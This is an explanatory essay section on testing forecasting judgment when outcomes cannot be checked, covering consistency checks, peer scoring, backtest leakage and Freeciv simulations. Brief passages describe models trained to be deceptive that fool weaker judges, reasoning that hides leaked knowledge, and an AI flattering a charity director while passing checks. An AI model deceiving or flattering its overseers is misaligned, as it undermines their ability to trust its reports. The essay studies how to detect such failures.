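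### Reasons to use the record anyway

Defenders of the argument can accept all this and reply that even a weak correlation provides some evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, a forecaster two standard deviations above average would do better in the new field than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 67% of the time. At 0.7 the figure is 87%. In 2015 Alexander claimed only that opinions about ancient migration carry a little information about economics. If someone has to choose between two strangers' opinions and knows nothing else about them, it is sensible to choose the stranger with the better record.

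This reply works as long as the loading is more likely to be positive than negative. That is plausible for most subjects, since basic mistakes such as ignoring base rates or contradicting oneself make judgments worse almost everywhere. The reply is weaker when other evidence is available, because a specialist's arguments or a record in a closely related field could easily outweigh a signal this weak.

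Another good reply is that the alternatives have the same problem. Experts on extinction don't get feedback about extinction either, and in the tournament they were no more accurate overall than the superforecasters on the questions that could be scored. It would be inconsistent to reject forecasters' records because nobody knows how far they extend, and then rely on experts' credentials, unless there were some reason to think the credentials extend further. There is such a reason for AI progress, where the experts' forecasts have been more accurate. But their advantage is in predicting technical results over a few years. Extending it to the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is a further step, and the loading needed to justify that step is missing, as it was for the forecasters.

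Some of the missing evidence will arrive in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others concern global temperatures, research spending and public health emergencies. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the results to check whether people who were accurate over about three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the best forecasters over eight years hold different views about extinction. A strong correlation between three-year and eight-year accuracy would make it more reasonable to rely on forecasters' records for questions a little further ahead, though 2100 would still be 70 years away.

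## Ways to test judgment when no outcome is available

Someone who has to decide this year whether to trust an AI's estimate of extinction risk can't wait until 2030 for better evidence. In place of an outcome, researchers have tried checking forecasts against one another, scoring forecasters against their peers, asking models about past events they supposedly don't know about, simulating artificial worlds, and measuring how fast accuracy falls as questions get harder. Each method has produced useful results, but a forecaster can pass any of these tests without good judgment.

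### Checking forecasts against one another

Researchers can check whether forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a country will default on its debt in the 2040s, and a 40% chance that it will default and its government will fall in that decade. These probabilities can't both be right, because the second outcome includes a default and so can't be more likely than a default.

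A trader can turn this mistake into a sure profit. At these probabilities, the forecaster should be willing to buy, for 40p, a ticket that pays £1 if the country defaults and the government falls, and to sell, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if the country defaults. After both trades, the forecaster is 10p down.

| Outcome | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays out | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
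| Default, and the government falls | £1 | £1 | −£0.10 |
| Default, but the government survives | Nothing | £1 | −£1.10 |
| No default | Nothing | Nothing | −£0.10 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into a test for language models. They ask a model several related questions separately, then calculate how much a trader could be certain of winning from its answers. If the model gives an event a probability *p* and its opposite a probability *q*, the certain profit is

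−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 100%. It is 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for answers of 89% and 1%. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the same error produces a higher score near 0% and 100%. The researchers count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. On the same scale, the forecasts about the default get 0.011, so they narrowly fail.

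They tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that resolved in mid-2024. The table shows how strongly the size of a system's violations correlated with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent systems forecast better.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
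| "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and no less likely than the two together require | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either alone, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities did best, perhaps because a system can't satisfy it by answering 50% to everything.

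Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Error rates on college subjects in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. If consistency were related to accuracy only through what MMLU measures, it couldn't correlate with Brier scores more strongly than MMLU error rates do, but overall it does. This suggests that consistency helps predict accuracy beyond general capability, but the evidence is weak because there were few models and MMLU is an imperfect measure of general capability.

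Making a system more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers to reduce the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its accuracy and its consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve. Chandak and colleagues' model also made more consistent long-range forecasts after training, possibly in part because it became more cautious. Some inconsistency is noise. FutureSearch's agents used to give different answers to the same question an hour apart, and averaging several runs would reduce this variation without improving the reasoning in any of them.

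Consistency checks also can't show which of two coherent views of the world is correct. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 30% can both pass all ten checks.

### Scoring forecasters against their peers

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an organiser recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to try to be accurate, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

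Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a careless answer. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. A lazy guess gives zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them gains by switching. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, the other two have to do it as well to win. The method therefore needs some forecasters who care about being right.

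The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on questions about things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which would resolve within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery for the same prize. Everyone gave a central estimate and four others describing the range they expected. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better, and the control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average error.

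| Group | Error of central estimate | Error of all five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For the central estimate, scoring people against superforecasters worked as well as scoring them against outcomes, but it worked slightly worse for the full range. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this test differed slightly from the proposed method, in which two similar groups predict each other. Participants may have assumed the superforecasters would be close to the truth and so tried to predict the truth itself. The superforecasters were also competing for a prize based on real outcomes, which nobody could offer on a question whose answer can't be checked.

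A second study used the method as intended. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both teams had read the published research, though, so their agreement could reflect shared sources. The teams also forecast total deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual toll was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September.

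Rewarding people for matching another group's forecast can encourage conformity. Someone who believes that the risk of a disaster is 10%, but expects the other group to say 2%, earns most by saying 2%. In the anonymous survey after the Covid study, seven of the 19 people who answered admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Lehmann gives the example of a game that two players win by giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of rewarding honesty when nobody can verify the answers, and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet.

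*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) offers a partial remedy: a market that may close at random after any forecast and pays most participants according to how close their forecasts were to the final one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so a person with unusual information has a reason to reveal it and persuade later forecasters. This helps when one person knows something the others don't, but not when everyone shares a bias.

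*Peer prediction*, a related method for language models, rewards a model when its answer helps a second model guess a third model's answer. If the second model raises its probability for the third model's answer from 20% to 60% after seeing the first model's answer, the reward is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used these rewards to train a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful. It recovered most of its truthfulness, even though the second model had only 0.135 billion parameters. By contrast, a model asked to judge answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

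Peer prediction could therefore help weak systems supervise strong ones. But the proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that the models have the same prior beliefs, or that there are many models with varied beliefs. If every model has learned the same mistake, a model can score well by repeating it, because doing so helps predict the others' answers.

### Past events hidden from the model

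Language models learn from text collected up to a certain date, the *training cutoff*. In 2025, researchers can ask a model whose training text ends in 2023 to forecast the events of 2024, and score its forecasts the same day. This method, called *backtesting*, becomes unreliable when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model, a problem known as *leakage*.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found leakage in several places, including questions that reveal their own answers. For example, someone could reasonably have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question had resolved by 2025 can infer that the answer is no. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way.

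Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited to older pages. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned an article about how the Electoral College works. The date had no special link to American politics until the riot of 2021, so the search results reflected later information. Models' official cutoff dates aren't fully reliable either. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

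Most events that would make good test questions happened before the newest models' training cutoffs. Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date only partly solves this problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Without this instruction, the models did much better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, possibly because election news is so widespread.

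To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data probably included the outcomes, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a training cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events after both cutoffs (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the 2024 questions probably came from having the outcomes in its training data.

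Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal this leakage, which makes a backtest harder to clean up. About 98% of the written explanations mentioned nothing from after the date in the instruction, but the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. Models trained for reasoning had the tidiest explanations and the largest remaining gaps. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that breaks an explanation into separate claims, checks the date of each, and bases the forecast only on those that pass. Even then, a model that has memorised the outcome could favour the permitted claims that point towards it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead tries to measure the leakage and adjust the scores.

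A backtest can also reward gambling, even without leakage. Suppose 20 questions about American politics all depend on a presidential election that is a toss-up. A forecaster who says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who assumes a particular candidate will win, and says 90% or 10% accordingly, scores 0.01 if that candidate wins and 0.81 if not. The gambler's expected score is worse, at 0.41, but if several models gamble, one of them will probably top the rankings.

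The safest backtests use only events from after the model's release, which limits the length of the forecasts they can test. If a model came out a year ago, researchers can test its one-year forecasts but not its ten-year ones.

### Replaying a simulated world

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking models to forecast a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute built from Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight one another. Computer players play the game to turn 60, and a program writes a report of about 300 lines on each civilisation's cities, money and history. Models then answer questions about later turns, such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game continues, and the answers are available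 at once. No model can have learned the answers in training, because each game is new.

Researchers can also use a saved game to score causal forecasts. Suppose republics tend to be richer than other civilisations. Either being a republic makes them rich, or rich civilisations are more likely to become republics. Real history happens only once, so researchers usually can't tell which explanation is right. In Freeciv, they can copy a saved game, turn one civilisation into a republic, change nothing else, and play on.

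In trials with nine models, the researchers either made this change or gave a civilisation 500 extra gold. Telling the models about the change moved every model's forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game, by 0.013 to 0.062 on average. The models seem to have responded to the change itself and not just to the word "if", because adding a meaningless condition hardly affected the Brier score of Claude Opus 4.5 (0.165, compared with 0.169 without it). But that model predicted the effects of the real change poorly, scoring 0.360 on the question about the republic, much worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

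This could help test a method that researchers described to Alexander in November. An AI could approximate a causal forecast by making a separate conditional forecast for every combination of background facts, such as whether the economy was already weak. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a program. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

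Replaying the same game many times, which Lee and colleagues suggest as a later addition, would also remove much of the luck from scoring. If an event happens in 72 of 100 replays, a 70% forecast is off by about two percentage points, whereas a single outcome would make it look off by 30 or 70.

It is less clear how much success in Freeciv reveals about forecasting real events. Across 30 models, rankings in the game correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions and at about 0.48 with a general index of capability. A model could do well by understanding strategy games, whose rules are fixed and whose computer players don't adapt as people do. There is also no good human comparison yet. Ten people tried 24 of the questions, and their average forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the options.

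### How accuracy falls with distance

When a question can't be checked, researchers can at least extrapolate from questions that can. They can score forecasts made one month, one year and five years ahead, or forecasts of common, rare and unprecedented events, and see how accuracy changes. Alexander considers this the main task now that AI matches the best people on ordinary questions, and asks how AI's success "decays" as questions become less traditional.

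Such extensions can be unreliable, as the results from Freeciv show. Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead and 0.287 on questions 150 turns ahead. Extending a straight line through these points gives 0.328 at 210 turns, but the actual score was 0.264. The models would have done better at 210 turns by answering 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Because that strategy's accuracy never falls with distance, the rate of decline isn't enough by itself to measure judgment.

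The best forecaster at short range may also forecast poorly at long range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models on questions with numerical answers, such as the size of a civilisation's treasury. The correlation between general capability and accuracy was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, so the more capable models tended to do worse at the longer range.

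The same thing happened with real data. The researchers gave models the first 12 weeks of measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, without saying what the numbers measured. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) and worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Correlations were similarly negative for Covid cases, house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation, but not for influenza. The more capable models were better at detecting accelerating growth, but projected it too far ahead. In artificial data, the reversal appeared when exponential growth ended in a collapse, but not when steady growth did.

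Most benchmarks would miss this failure because they use yes-or-no questions. Suppose two models predict that an epidemic will keep growing, but it fades to 200 cases. Asked for a number that the total had a 90% chance of staying below, one model had answered 1,000 and the other 100,000. Asked whether there would be more than 100 cases, both probably answered yes with high confidence and got almost the same Brier score. A rule that scores the 90% estimates gives a penalty of 0.1 for each case by which they were too high, so the first model's penalty is 80 and the second's is 9,980. On Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, the more capable models did better even at the longest range.

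Telling a model what the data were about helped with Covid, where it reversed the result, but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis 46 times out of 48 when asked directly. One model wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but followed the trend anyway and gave an estimate about seven million times too high. Newer models may not make this mistake. But anyone extrapolating to a question that can't be checked would still have to assume that no similar reversal happens beyond the last question that could be scored.

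We can measure how far away an event is in time and how rare it is, though rare events take a long time to collect outside a simulation. There is no agreed measure of how strange a question is, so it is hard to say whether a superintelligent AI is twice or ten times as far from ordinary politics as a new pandemic.

### What each test adds to the argument

The argument for trusting a forecasting record on questions we can't check assumes that skill carries over between subjects we can check, and that the uncheckable questions require the same skill. Different tests support different parts of this argument.

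| Test | What a good result supports | How to pass without good judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Answers to uncheckable questions avoid some logical errors | Hold a coherent but mistaken view |
| Scoring against peers | Forecasters have a reason to work hard on uncheckable questions | Guess what others will say |
| Past events | Skill carries over to more checkable subjects | Remember the outcomes |
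| Simulated worlds | Skill extends to causal questions | Understand the game |
| Graded distance | Skill persists as questions get closer to uncheckable ones | Do well only at the distances tested |

Backtests and simulations mainly strengthen the claim that skill carries over between subjects. Freeciv goes a little further because it tests causal questions, which are often uncheckable when they concern real policies. Graded tests give the most direct evidence on whether uncheckable questions need the same skill, but they rely on an extrapolation that has already failed in some cases.

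Consistency checks and peer scoring apply directly to answers that can't be checked against outcomes, so they don't require a track record and could also reveal some failures of candour. An outsider who suspected an AI of flattering a charity's director could ask it separately how likely the charity's programme is to reduce malaria, how likely a rival programme is to do better for the same money, and how likely the director is to regret the choice. Answers that don't fit together would indicate a problem, but an AI could also pass this check by flattering the director consistently.
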